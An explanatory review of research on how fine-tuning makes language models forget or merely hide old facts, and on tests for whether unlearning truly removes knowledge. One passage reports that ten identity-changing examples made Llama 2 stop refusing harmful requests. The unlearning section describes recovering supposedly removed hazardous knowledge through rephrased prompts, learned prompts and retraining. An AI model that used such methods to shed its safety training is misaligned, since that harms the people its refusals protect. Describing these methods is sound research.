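A model designed to use few weights at a time gives better results, at least for new facts. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one feed-forward layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a table of a million memory slots, of which each token reads only a few. For each batch of training text, they updated only the 500 slots with the highest scores on

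score = (slot's share of all reads in this batch) × log[(B + 1) / (b + 1)]

Here B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and b is the number of those that read the slot. The sample had 1,000 batches, so the second factor is log 1,001, or about 6.9, for a slot that none of them read, and zero for a slot that all of them read, which stays unchanged.

The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and tested it on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions. Its score fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning of an ordinary model. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, applied the method to a smaller Qwen model and also saw little forgetting. However, the model improved by only 2.5 percentage points on the medical exam questions they were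 teaching it, less than with LoRA or full fine-tuning. Neither group trained its model on facts that contradicted what it already knew, the case in which using little-used neurons failed in GPT-2.

O'Neill and colleagues tried another way to separate updates, adding a penalty that made each new LoRA update act on different directions from the earlier ones. The penalty cut the average overlap between updates by more than half, but accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts barely changed (46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without). If later updates had mainly been overwriting earlier ones, reducing the overlap should have helped more, but the overlap was below 1% even without the penalty, so there was little to reduce.

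### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the GPT-2 experiment exactly on newer models, but several studies test parts of it. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) reports that edits made with ROME and similar methods damaged unrelated facts in small transformers trained on artificial data. Contradictory edits did more damage the further the new answer lay from the old one. Even edits that corrected a model's mistakes reduced its accuracy on other facts, so the harm does not depend on the new answer being false. The paper proposes that models arrange related facts in a geometric pattern, which an edit can break. Similar effects appeared in pre-trained language models.

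Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, come closest to a replication. They looked for "confident conflicts", which are places where the training text continues in a way that the model had firmly ruled out. To find them, they used the probability of the correct next token together with the entropy of the model's prediction:

H = −Σ p log p

Suppose the correct token has a probability of 5%. If the model spreads the other 95% evenly over 19 tokens, it is uncertain, and H is about 3.0. If it puts all 95% on one other token, it is confident, and H is about 0.2. Training has to raise the correct token's probability from 5% in both cases, but in the confident case it also has to lower the probability of one strongly favoured token.

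Diao and colleagues fine-tuned models from the Qwen and GLM families on 19,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. When they ignored the tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, forgetting on general benchmarks almost disappeared, but the models also learned less mathematics. They therefore developed a gentler method, which multiplies the loss at each token by its entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Ordinary fine-tuning cut Qwen3-4B's average score on general benchmarks from 81.1 to 76.5, while the weighted version cut it only to 80.1 and produced almost the same result in mathematics. For GLM4-9B, the weighting prevented only about a third of the drop in the general score.

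These results, from models with 4 to 32 billion weights, support the idea that contradictions do more harm than new material. But a conflict in a worked solution may be just an unexpected choice of words, and the benchmarks measured broad abilities, such as following instructions, rather than tracking a set of unrelated facts.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, provide evidence that contradictory training does not always destroy earlier knowledge. Earlier researchers had usually fine-tuned a model on one edit until it learned it, then moved on to the next. After 1,000 edits made this way, Llama 3's success rate on the first fifth had dropped to 51%. When the researchers instead went through the whole set repeatedly, as in ordinary training, the success rate on every fifth reached at least 97%. They also trained on several edits at a time and changed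 only one matrix or layer. The table shows the results after training on 3,000 false facts from CounterFact. General ability is an average over five benchmarks, including Natural Questions.

| Model | New answer to the trained prompt | New answer after unrelated text | General ability before | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.7% | 33.2% | 57.3% | 57.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.7% | 39.5% | 44.8% | 41.5% |
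| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.7% | 11.8% | 58.5% | 58.5% |

Three thousand contradictions did little or no measurable harm to two of the three models. Benchmarks could miss damage to individual facts, but they would detect losses as large as those Clemente and colleagues saw after ten contradictions. The training procedure seems to explain much of the difference. Yang and colleagues also tried changing all the weights, as Clemente and colleagues did in their basic condition, and dropped the approach because it disrupted the models' general abilities.

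The new answers were also shallow, in that putting unrelated text in front of the prompt often stopped the model from giving them. The method may have left the rest of the model intact partly because it changed so little about each fact.

### Whether the old knowledge is really gone

A higher loss on old text, or lower accuracy on old facts, does not by itself show that the knowledge is gone from the weights. Neither Clemente and colleagues, who measured recall, nor the researchers who tested newer models ran a recovery test. Some of the lost recall might therefore have returned, as it did in Palit and colleagues' experiments.

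Researchers could apply Zheng and colleagues' retraining test to the GPT-2 experiment by retraining the damaged model on half of the original 2,000 facts and testing it on the other half. If recall of the other half returned, the contradictions had mostly masked the unrelated knowledge; otherwise, the case for overwriting would be much stronger. The results for little-used neurons suggest that at least some recall would return.

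The capacity argument is stronger, because part of it does not depend on what a model outputs. Suppose a model can hold 24 million bits and already holds 23 million. If it then learns 4 million bits of unrelated material, it must lose at least 3 million of the original bits, and no recovery test can recover all of them. The experiments with English and Spanish support this reasoning. Throughout training, the replay penalty rewarded the saturated model for predicting English as it had before, much as a recovery test would. If the English had only been masked, training should have restored it without giving up Spanish. Training failed to do this, although a better method might have found a more efficient arrangement of the weights.

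But the argument does not show what a full model loses. The model might lose rare facts entirely, or predict a great deal of text slightly less well. The argument also has little bearing on a single correction, which takes up very few bits. When training does remove a contradicted fact from a large model, the more likely reason is that training changed the weights that produced the old answer, as in the four-entry matrix, where Rome replaced Paris.

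## The view that masking and loss are two separate processes

Palit and colleagues argued in October 2026 that training could do two different things to old knowledge, which would explain why there is evidence for both masking and overwriting. In their account, training on new facts moves the internal vectors for many old facts in one common direction, which hides those facts but leaves them intact. It also disturbs each old fact separately, and this damage builds up. The hidden facts can return, sometimes without any intervention, but the separate damage does not reverse on its own.

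### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Palit and colleagues trained a transformer with eight attention layers and no MLP layers on biographies of 4,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They randomly split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves. The 2,000 people in group A had answers only from the first half, and the 2,000 in group B had answers only from the second. After pre-training, the model recalled all these facts.

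The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people and nothing else. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both old groups fell slowly and steadily. When the answers came only from group B's half, group B's facts suffered little at first, but recall of group A went through three phases:

1. **Collapse.** Recall fell from 100% to 12% within about 50 training steps, before the model had learned most of the new facts.
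2. **Recovery.** Recall partly returned as the model learned the new facts, although group A never reappeared in the training data.
3. **Erosion.** Recall then declined slowly and did not come back.

An otherwise identical transformer with MLP layers went through the same phases. Its recall of group A fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and then declined to 75%.

The errors at the low point suggest that the model had kept most of the facts. The transformer without MLP layers recalled only 12% of them, but for 86% it still gave the right answer the highest score within group A's half of the answers. If someone in group A came from Boston, for instance, Boston usually still scored above every other city in that half, and only cities in the other half scored higher.

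### How new facts move all the old ones

To explain the three phases, Palit and colleagues built a much smaller model that stores facts as links from keys to answers, like the four-entry matrix that linked France to Paris. Each fact i has the key

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1−α) eᵢ

The vector μ is the same for every fact, while eᵢ is a random vector that belongs to fact i alone. Both have length one, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the key is shared. In the biographies, the shared part could come from the wording, since a sentence such as "The hometown of [name] is" looks the same for everyone. The model processes a key in three steps:

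h = W₁k

x = √d × h / ‖h‖

p = softmax(W₂x)

The first matrix turns the key into a hidden vector h with d entries. A normalisation step rescales h to a fixed length, √d, as a transformer does before its final matrix. The second matrix scores every possible answer. In the standard version, d is 128, α is 0.5, and there are 32 possible answers, split into two halves. Groups A and B and the new set each contain 128 facts, and the new answers all come from group B's half.

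During fine-tuning, each new fact b produces an error δ_b, which is the direction in which a small move of its hidden vector would raise the loss fastest. Gradient descent changes W₁ to move the vector the opposite way. An old fact a does not appear in the training data, but its hidden vector is W₁k_a, so it moves whenever W₁ changes. With n new facts and a step of size η,

change in h_a = −(η/n) Σ_b (k_b · k_a) δ_b

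The Louvre's answer changed in the same way when training altered the capital of France, in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. Here the overlap between any new key and any old one is

k_b · k_a = α + √(α(1−α)) (μ · e_a + μ · e_b) + (1−α) e_b · e_a

Random vectors with many entries are almost at right angles, so the dot products on the right are small (typically about 0.09 when d is 128) and vary in sign. Dropping them leaves an overlap of about α for every pair, and therefore

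change in h_a ≈ −ηα δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error of the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact a is, so all the old hidden vectors move by the same amount in the same direction.

The shift hides old facts only if the average error favours some answers over others. At the start of fine-tuning, the model spreads its predictions about new people over both halves of the answers, but the right answers all lie in one half. Training on each new fact therefore moves probability towards that half, and these changes add up. The changes that favour particular answers within the half differ from fact to fact and largely cancel.

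Suppose the right answer for someone in group A scores 6, the next-best answer in the same half scores 3, and the best answer in the other half scores 2. If the shift adds 5 to every score in the other half, the best answer there scores 7 and the model gets the fact wrong. But the right answer still has the highest score in group A's half, so the model will be right again if the shift goes away.

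Kaplan and colleagues' theory of how Bergadena damaged Milan treated the pushes from new facts as random fluctuations. Palit and colleagues add the part of those pushes that does not cancel out, which can be much larger when the new answers are concentrated in one region.

The derivation also explains why the collapse comes first. The error on a single new fact affects that fact's hidden vector with weight 1/n, while the average error affects every vector with weight α. With 128 new facts and an α of 0.5, the second weight is 64 times the first. The model therefore learns what the new facts have in common long before it learns any of them individually.

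### Why the shift grows and then retreats

The approximation above gives the shift's direction but does not show why it reverses. For that, Palit and colleagues derived an equation for its length, s. In simplified form, it assumes that all the new facts have hidden vectors with the same shared length s and the same individual length σ:

ds/dt = α√d × σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

- ds/dt is the speed at which the shift grows. A negative value means that it is shrinking.
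- γ_sh, the shared margin, measures how much the shared direction favours the right answers to the new facts over the model's current predictions.
- γ_ind, the individual margin, measures the same thing for the part of each hidden vector that is specific to its fact. It is negative while that part points to a wrong answer and positive once it points to the right one.
- The denominator grows with the length of the hidden vector, because a push of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one.

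Everything outside the inner bracket is positive, so the sign of σγ_sh − sγ_ind determines whether the shift grows or shrinks. The first term is the benefit of moving towards the right half of the answers. The second comes from normalisation, which fixes the total length, so a larger shared part leaves less room for the individual part. The individual part's share of the length is σ/√(s² + σ²), so it has shrunk to 71% of its original size when s equals σ.

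At the start of fine-tuning, s is zero, so only the first term matters. The shared margin is positive because moving towards group B's half improves the predictions for the new people, and the shift begins to grow. Once the predictions have moved to that half, the shared direction can't help the model choose between the answers there, and the shared margin falls to almost zero.

By then the second term is larger. The model is still confidently wrong about most of the new facts, so shrinking their individual parts lowers the loss. If σ and s are both 1, γ_sh is 0.1 and γ_ind is −2, the bracket is 0.1 + 2 = 2.1 and the shift keeps growing. Until s reaches about 0.7σ, the shift's growth also makes it grow faster.

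Once the model has learned the individual facts, γ_ind turns positive. If γ_ind is +2, the bracket becomes 0.1 − 2 = −1.9. The shift now obscures useful information about the new people, so training reduces it. Because the same shift also affects the old facts, reducing it makes them reappear.

A fuller version of the equation, which does not assume equal lengths, matched the simulated shift to within 1% of its range. The researchers also removed each ingredient in turn. As they reduced the shared part of the keys, the collapse slowed until only gradual forgetting remained. Drawing the new answers from both halves had a similar effect. The old vectors still moved together almost as far, but the push towards one half of the answers was ten times weaker. Without normalisation, the equation reduces to ds/dt = αγ_sh, which has no term to reverse the shift. The old facts then collapsed and never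 recovered, and replacing normalisation with a ReLU gave the same result.

### What does not come back

The small overlaps left out of the derivation cause the erosion. They shift each old fact in a different direction, and no term in the equations reverses the shift. This drift also makes some wrong answers more likely than others. When the small model got a group A fact wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as that of a randomly chosen new fact.

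If collapse and erosion are separate, preventing one should not prevent the other. Palit and colleagues tested this by removing the shared part of every update while the small model trained. The collapse disappeared and the model still learned the new facts. But after 5,000 steps, it recalled only 45% of group A's facts, compared with 51% without the intervention.

Replay had a similarly uneven effect. When the researchers mixed 16 of group A's 128 facts into the training data, recall of the other 112 was 50% at the low point, up from 17% without replay, but final recall was only 62%, up from 54%. Replay countered the shift shared by all the old facts but did little to prevent the separate drift of each fact that wasn't replayed.

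Recovery is incomplete for other reasons besides erosion. The force that undoes the shift weakens as the errors on the new facts disappear, so some of the shift can remain. The second matrix, W₂, also develops a bias towards the new answers that training never reverses. Freezing W₂ raised the recovered recall slightly, from 56% to 61%.

### Subtracting the shift in a transformer

The small model has these ingredients by construction, so the researchers went back to the transformer to see whether a shared shift caused the collapse there too. They compared the scores for each old fact before and during fine-tuning and split the change into two parts:

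z_a(t) − z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)

Here z_a(t) is the list of scores for fact a after t steps. The common part, c(t), is the average change over all group A facts about the same attribute, such as birthplace, and v_a(t) is whatever is left for that one fact.

Subtracting c(t) removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. Recall of group A was almost perfect at what had been the low point, and in the transformer with MLP layers it rose there from 53% to 99%. This is good evidence that the model still stored the facts, because the correction was the same for everyone in the group and could not have supplied any one person's birthplace.

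Keeping only the shift, c(t), produced a collapse and a recovery, but the collapse was shallower than the real one. The shift apparently brings recall of many facts close to failure, and the separate drift then makes it fail. The two processes therefore interact during the collapse, even though only the shift reverses.

The timing also fits the theory. Across five combinations of learning rate and batch size, the low point came between steps 34 and 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. That range is not a general threshold, because with 125 new people instead of 500, the low point came when the model already recalled 89% of the new facts. In the small model, however, the shift always peaked when the individual margin turned positive. The theory does not explain why higher learning rates made the collapse deeper.

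To find which weights produced the shift, Palit and colleagues restored one group at a time to its values before fine-tuning. In the transformer without MLP layers, the attention weights that write content into the residual stream accounted for 84% of the shift, and those that determine which words the model attends to accounted for 11%. In the transformer with MLP layers, the MLP layers accounted for about half of the shift. The collapse therefore mostly changes the content the model writes about each fact and has little to do with which words it attends to.

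### Removing one direction from OLMo 2 1B

A pretrained language model has learned its facts from ordinary text, so nobody has arranged its keys or answers to suit the theory. Palit and colleagues tested OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on 422 facts from CounterFact. In separate runs, they fine-tuned it on new facts about invented people, with randomly assigned employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages, and about real products whose manufacturers the model did not know. They chose new answers that did not share a first token with any of the old ones.

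Recall of the old facts first rose from 87% to about 93%. The fine-tuning documents always gave an answer straight after the relation, which made the model more likely to give an answer at all. The model had already ranked the right answer above the other possible answers for most of the facts it had failed to recall. In the run on invented people, recall then collapsed, partly returned as the model learned about them, and then gradually declined. Using four times as many invented people made the collapse deeper and longer. In the run on real products, recall fell more slowly but never recovered.

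The researchers could not average the scores as before, because the old questions varied too much in wording. They reasoned that if a shared shift dominates the update, it should appear as the largest term in the singular value decomposition of each weight change, W(t) − W(0). They computed this term for 112 weight matrices and subtracted it:

W_edited = W(t) − σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

The term made up about 15% of the squared size of a typical update. The control was to subtract a random rank-one matrix of the same size. The table shows recall with and without these edits.

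| New facts | Training step | Old facts, unedited | Old facts, largest direction removed | Old facts, random direction removed | New facts, unedited | New facts, largest direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

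Removing the largest direction restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random one did nothing. But removing the largest direction also made the model worse at the new facts, so the edit might have had the same effect as stopping the training earlier. Palit and colleagues tested this by comparing each edited model with the unedited one at the point in training when both recalled the same share of the new facts. When both recalled 21% of the new facts about products, the edited model still recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one 81%. At 34% the gap was wider, 88% to 73%, and at 66% it was 79% to 72%. The edit therefore preserved more of the old facts than stopping early would have, although the advantage was sometimes only seven percentage points.

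The equation may explain why recall returned by itself only after training on invented people. Their names give no information about their employers or birth cities. Once the model's guesses have moved to the right region of answers, the shared direction doesn't help it choose among them, so the shared margin falls to about zero and training reverses the shift. With products, a car probably comes from a carmaker, so the shared direction can keep helping the model choose the manufacturer. This keeps the shared margin positive and the shift in place. The old facts stay hidden, but most were not erased, since the edit restored them.

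If this is right, whatever helps a model generalise from new facts also prevents it from recovering old ones. Most real facts probably resemble the products more than the invented people, so ordinary fine-tuning may often leave old facts hidden until someone intervenes. But people and products also differ in other ways, and Palit and colleagues acknowledge that one of these could explain the result.

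The edit has another weakness as a recovery test. It requires the original weights, so subtracting part of W(t) − W(0) restores part of a saved copy. In the four-entry matrix, training replaced "Paris" with "Rome" through a single rank-one change. Removing the largest direction of that change would undo all of it and bring "Paris" back, even though the trained matrix held no trace of the old link. The edit to OLMo shows that the rest of the update had left the old facts largely intact. The recovery during training is better evidence of whether the trained weights still contained those facts, because it used no saved weights.

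### Is the damage always in the largest direction?

Earlier work on other models also traced forgetting to a few large directions. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) examines "intruder dimensions", which are prominent new singular directions that LoRA can introduce into a weight matrix. Scaling one of them down changes the matrix to

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)uᵢσᵢvᵢᵀ

where W₀ is the original matrix and ΔW is the fine-tuning update. A λ of 1 leaves the fine-tuned matrix as it is, and a λ of 0 removes the direction completely. In RoBERTa, an older language model, halving such a direction reduced forgetting by more than 10% and always cost less than 2% in accuracy on the new task. In one case, a λ of 0.7 cut forgetting by 33% with no measurable cost. The paper measures forgetting by the loss on pre-training text, so the result concerns general language ability more than particular facts.

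Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, obtained good results from the opposite edit, keeping the large terms of each weight change and removing the many small ones. For a square matrix, they discarded every term smaller than about 2.9 times the median. They reasoned that the large terms carry the new task, while the small ones are mostly noise that builds up during training.

They tested this edit on two models, each fine-tuned on seven tasks, and measured nine other abilities. In the 30 cases where fine-tuning had lowered a score by at least three percentage points, the edit recovered 81% of the drop on average. The models also kept 97% of their accuracy on the fine-tuned tasks. The edit kept the largest directions, so it would have preserved the damage if the damage had been in them.

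The difference may come partly from when the researchers made the edit. Palit and colleagues found that the largest direction closely matches the shared shift only during the collapse. In their transformer with MLP layers, the cosine similarity between the shift and the effect of the edit fell from 0.97 at the low point to 0.49 after 1,200 steps. Abro and Tahir repaired models that had finished training, and most of their benchmarks tested broad abilities such as mathematics. Their edit also uses the original weights, so it may restore content that fine-tuning had erased. The largest direction is therefore a good place to look for hidden facts early in training, but it is not reliable in general.

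### Spurious forgetting

Palit and colleagues took the term "spurious forgetting" from Zheng and colleagues, who used it for a loss of performance without a loss of knowledge. In their 2025 experiment, brief retraining on half of a group of invented people restored the answers about the other half. They summarised their explanation as

task performance = task alignment + underlying knowledge

where task alignment is the ability to apply stored knowledge to a given kind of question. The formula is a slogan more than a measurement, but they did find a physical trace of the lost alignment. The first 150 steps of the new training changed the weights in nearly the same space as the earlier training on questions had, which suggests that those steps mainly undid it. Later steps moved the weights in different directions, especially in the lowest layers. Keeping the lowest layers fixed raised accuracy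 after the new training from 11% to 44%, while the best of the other techniques they tried reached 22%.

The same researchers also saw Llama 2, a chat model with 7 billion weights, suddenly lose and regain its safe behaviour. The model at first refused every harmful request in a test set. After training on ten examples that gave it a new identity as an obedient assistant, it refused none, and after training on ten examples of refusals, it refused about 99%. Zheng and colleagues find it implausible that ten examples could erase the effects of safety training, which typically uses over 100,000. However, ten refusals might also teach a model a good deal about refusing from scratch, so the return of safe behaviour is weaker evidence of masking than the return of birthdays that the model was not retrained on.

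Palit and colleagues suggest that the shared shift they report is one form of lost task alignment. The two experiments differ in how much recall returned without help. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose from a low of about 10% to only about 20% by the end of training, but retraining could still raise it to 96%. If masking and loss are separate processes, these figures mean that erosion had lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points, and nearly all of the drop that remained was due to masking that training had not removed. A lasting shift towards recent answers could also help explain why models in the twenty-fact study answered questions about earlier facts with later ones.

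### Available and accessible memories

Psychologists distinguished stored memories from retrievable ones long before anyone trained a language model. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, called a memory "available" if it is stored and "accessible" if the person can retrieve it. They analysed results from 929 high-school students who had heard lists of words grouped under category names, such as "cow" and "rat" under "four-footed animals". Only half of the students saw the category names again when they tried to recall the words.

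For a list of 48 words from 48 categories, students given the category names recalled about 20 more words than those without them, an improvement of 126%. Both groups had learned the list in the same way, so the difference must have arisen at recall. Students who had first tried without the names also recalled more words once they were given the names. Tulving and Pearlstone checked whether guessing could explain the benefit. On the list with the smallest reliable benefit, students gave 3.1 extra words on average. Only 0.16 of these would have been correct by chance, but the actual gain was 1.7.

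Experiments in which people learn one response to a word and then a different response to the same word are a closer parallel to contradictory training. *Recency and Recovery in Human Memory* (Bjork, 2001) describes how the newer response is easier to recall at first, but this advantage shrinks with time and can reverse. Rats showed the same pattern in a 1992 experiment, where they learned that a tone meant a shock and later that it meant food. A day after the second lesson, they mostly behaved as if expecting food, but after 28 days they more often behaved as if expecting a shock.

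Bjork explains this by distinguishing storage strength, which is how well a person has learned something, from retrieval strength, which is how easily it comes to mind. Learning a new response lowers the retrieval strength of the old one, but storage strength never falls. The collapse in a language model resembles a loss of retrieval strength, but erosion has no counterpart in this theory. The causes of recovery also differ, since old responses return in people and animals when practice stops. A model's weights do not change between training runs, and in the experiments by Palit and colleagues, old facts returned because training on the new ones continued.

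Early neural network research provides a more direct precedent. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) taught a small network 100 random associations and then five new ones, which damaged its memory of the originals. When they retrained it on only ten of the original 100, the other 90 at first improved almost as much as those ten. The effect depended on overlap between the inputs, much as the collapse depends on the shared part of the keys. If the inputs were at right angles to one another, retraining on one association would not improve the others.

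A network can even regain old associations while it learns unrelated ones. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, damaged a network's memory of one task by training it on a second, and then trained it on a third. After the first pass through the third task, performance on the original task had improved in 63% of 380 runs. Their explanation is that once the weights have moved away from a good setting for the old task, a step towards almost any unrelated setting is likely to bring them slightly closer to the good one.

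Some recovery could therefore happen without a shared shift or normalisation. But the benefit Harvey and Stone found was brief, and by the fifth pass fewer than half of the runs were still better than before. It also came at the start of new training, whereas the transformers' recall of old facts fell at the start and recovered later. Geometry alone also would not explain why recovery in the small model required normalisation.

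### From new facts to contradictory ones

None of the new facts that Palit and colleagues used contradicted an old one. They tested only one pretrained model. They describe their small model as deliberately extreme and expect recovery through normalisation to be weaker on real data. Applying their account to a contradicted fact is therefore an inference, and their equations suggest that such a fact would fare worse than its neighbours.

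For a fact in the training data, the small model's hidden vector changes at each step by approximately

−η(δ_b/n + αδ̄)

The first term is the fact's own error, and the second is the shared shift, which training can later withdraw. For an old fact that the new data do not mention, the first term is a sum of small pushes in roughly random directions. If the new data contradict the old fact and use the same key, the first term pushes directly from the old answer to the new one for as long as the model gets the new answer wrong. When the shared shift is withdrawn, the part of the vector specific to that fact points to the new answer, so the old one should not return.

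The shared shift may also be weaker when training contradicts many facts at once. A false answer usually belongs to the same category as the true one, as when Paris replaces Berlin. If the new answers are spread over the same cities as the old ones, the pushes towards particular cities mostly cancel, as they did when the new answers came from both halves. The shift could still be large if the new answers all came from a narrow set.

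A contradicted fact could still survive if a transformer can reach it through other keys or layers that the new training hardly changes. It could also survive if contradictory edits share something that a single intervention can undo. They seem to, since Holmov and colleagues reversed many unrelated edits with one mask, although that mask may have removed a signal peculiar to ROME and MEMIT.

The balance between masking and loss probably also depends on how much spare capacity the model has. Removing a shift cannot restore information that the weights no longer have room for, as in the saturated models that Marek and colleagues trained. On this account, correcting a batch of facts in a large model with spare capacity would temporarily mask many facts that the training never mentioned, but most of the lasting loss would be among the corrected facts.

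## Whether recovering a fact shows that it was still stored

The results of recovery tests are easy to misread as evidence for the masking or overwriting view. A fact may return because the weights still stored it or because the model relearned it during the test. If it doesn't return, it may have been erased, or the test may have been too weak to recover it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define exactly what a test should detect. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. Unlearning has removed this fact if the final weights would have been no different, apart from random variation in training, had the right answer been 1949. In symbols,

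I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the right answer, θ is the trained weights, which depend on Y, and U is the unlearning procedure. The mutual information I is the number of bits of information the final weights contain about the answer. With two equally likely years, I is between 0 and 1. The four-entry matrix met this standard because training on Rome produced the same matrix whether or not it had previously linked France to Paris.

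Nobody can calculate I for a large language model, so researchers try to extract the answer instead. If they succeed, and the test did not supply the answer, the weights hold at least the information that was extracted. If they fail, the weights may still hold information that the test did not recover.

### Answer likelihood

The simplest test measures how much probability the model still gives to the old answer, even if another answer scores higher. If the old answer scores higher than comparable wrong answers, the model has probably kept some information about it. A low score is weak evidence of removal, since a late layer may be cancelling the answer.

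If the wrong answers are less plausible than the right one, a model can choose correctly without knowing the fact. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found this problem in WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge. Always choosing the longest option gave 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they left the options out of the prompt and scored the probability of each answer separately, adjusted for length.

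Even a model that was never trained on a fact gives the right answer some probability. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. A model retrained on data that left out 1% of these authors gave the right answers about them an average probability of 0.17. The overlap between its own answers and the right ones was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, probably because answers to similar questions share much of their wording.

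The BLADE unlearning method scored at least 0.80 on a combined measure of forgetting and general usefulness, while a model retrained without the target data scored 0.66. Given how the measure combines its parts, BLADE could score that high only by making the right answers less likely than they are in a model that never saw them. This suggests that BLADE suppresses the answers. It also trains only LoRA matrices and leaves the original weights intact, so it masks the old content by design.

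### Rephrased prompts

Suppose a model trained to call Rome the capital of France still answers "Paris" when asked in Spanish. The prompt did not contain the answer, so the old link must have survived. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning in one language often fails to carry over to others and can even reinforce harmful content in them. Deeb and Roger cite a case in which changing the question format recovered knowledge of Harry Potter that a model had supposedly unlearned. Failing to recover a fact therefore doesn't show that it is gone, because a wording that nobody tried might still recover it.

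The result is harder to interpret when the prompt names the old answer, as a yes-or-no question does, because the model may just tend to agree. Yes-or-no questions may still detect traces too weak for recall, since Davidson and colleagues found that models learn to confirm a fact before they can recall it.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read an answer from a model's internal vectors. If it succeeds on facts left out of the probe's training, the vectors carry information about the answer, although the model may not use it. But the probe can also learn to guess, for example by learning from people's birthplaces that French names tend to go with French cities. To count as evidence that the model stored the facts, the probe's accuracy should therefore be higher on the trained model than on one that never learned them.

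A failed probe is weak evidence that the weights no longer store a fact. Deeb and Roger point out that probes did poorly on models treated with RMU, an unlearning method, although carefully written prompts could still recover the knowledge. RMU pushes the internal vectors for unwanted topics towards a random direction, so a probe finds only noise even if the weights could still produce the answer under other conditions. Researchers can also copy activations into the trained model from a version saved before the training, but these activations may already contain the answer.

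### Masks and learned prompts

Some tests train an extra component, such as a mask over the weights or a prefix for the prompt, to recover facts. Recovery is stronger evidence that the facts were still stored if the component works on facts it was not trained on, as the shared mask for ROME edits did. If the component fails, the facts may still be stored, because a single component may not be able to undo all the changes at once.

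A learned prompt can hold a surprising amount of information. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, considered a prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 that had brought an unlearned model to nearly 55% on about 1,300 four-option questions. They compared the prompt's capacity with the information in the correct answers:

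capacity of the prompt ≈ 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

information in the answers ≈ 1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

The prompt had room for the answers, but this does not prove that it contained them, and the researchers had made it using fewer than ten questions. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B until it had memorised the test, then used that copy and seven questions to find a prompt. Putting this prompt before the questions raised the accuracy of an ordinary copy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

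They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge. But the prompt might instead have helped the ordinary model use biology it had already learned, much as the prefixes trained by Baser and colleagues helped unedited models. Either way, the size of the improvement does not measure how much knowledge the unlearning had hidden.

Requiring the prompt to be short reduces this problem. Feng and colleagues recommend the adversarial compression ratio, which is the length of a text divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. If a ten-token prompt produces a fifty-token passage, the ratio is 5, and the prompt is unlikely to contain the whole passage. In earlier work that they cite, the ratio for Harry Potter material did not change after unlearning. The measure suits long passages better than single facts, because an answer such as "Paris" is rarely longer than the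 prompt.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger designed a test that allows much more retraining without supplying the answers. It has four steps:

1. Choose facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Split them at random into a retraining set, T, and a test set, V.
3. Unlearn both sets.
4. Retrain the model on T and measure its accuracy on V.

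As in Zheng and colleagues' retraining experiment on invented people, a large improvement on V must come from what the weights already held.

In 2024, Deeb and Roger applied the test mainly to Llama 3 8B. Three of their datasets covered knowledge from pre-training: twentieth-century events, exam questions in various subjects, and WMDP questions with the overlapping ones removed. A fourth contained birth years of invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. Each run used 628 questions for T and 157 for V. They used plain text for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing.

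They compared three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the loss on the unwanted text while keeping it low on other text. The second was RMU. The third trained the model on statements of the wrong answers, which is direct contradiction. They then calculated

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining)

For facts from pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods when unlearning lowered accuracy on other material by at most 5%. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%, retraining still restored much of the model's accuracy on the dates of events.

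The result for training on wrong answers extends the masking view beyond knowledge editing, because the facts were real and ordinary fine-tuning had contradicted them. But this training lowered accuracy less than the other methods did, so some facts counted as recovered had never disappeared. It also used every wrong option for each question instead of one consistent replacement.

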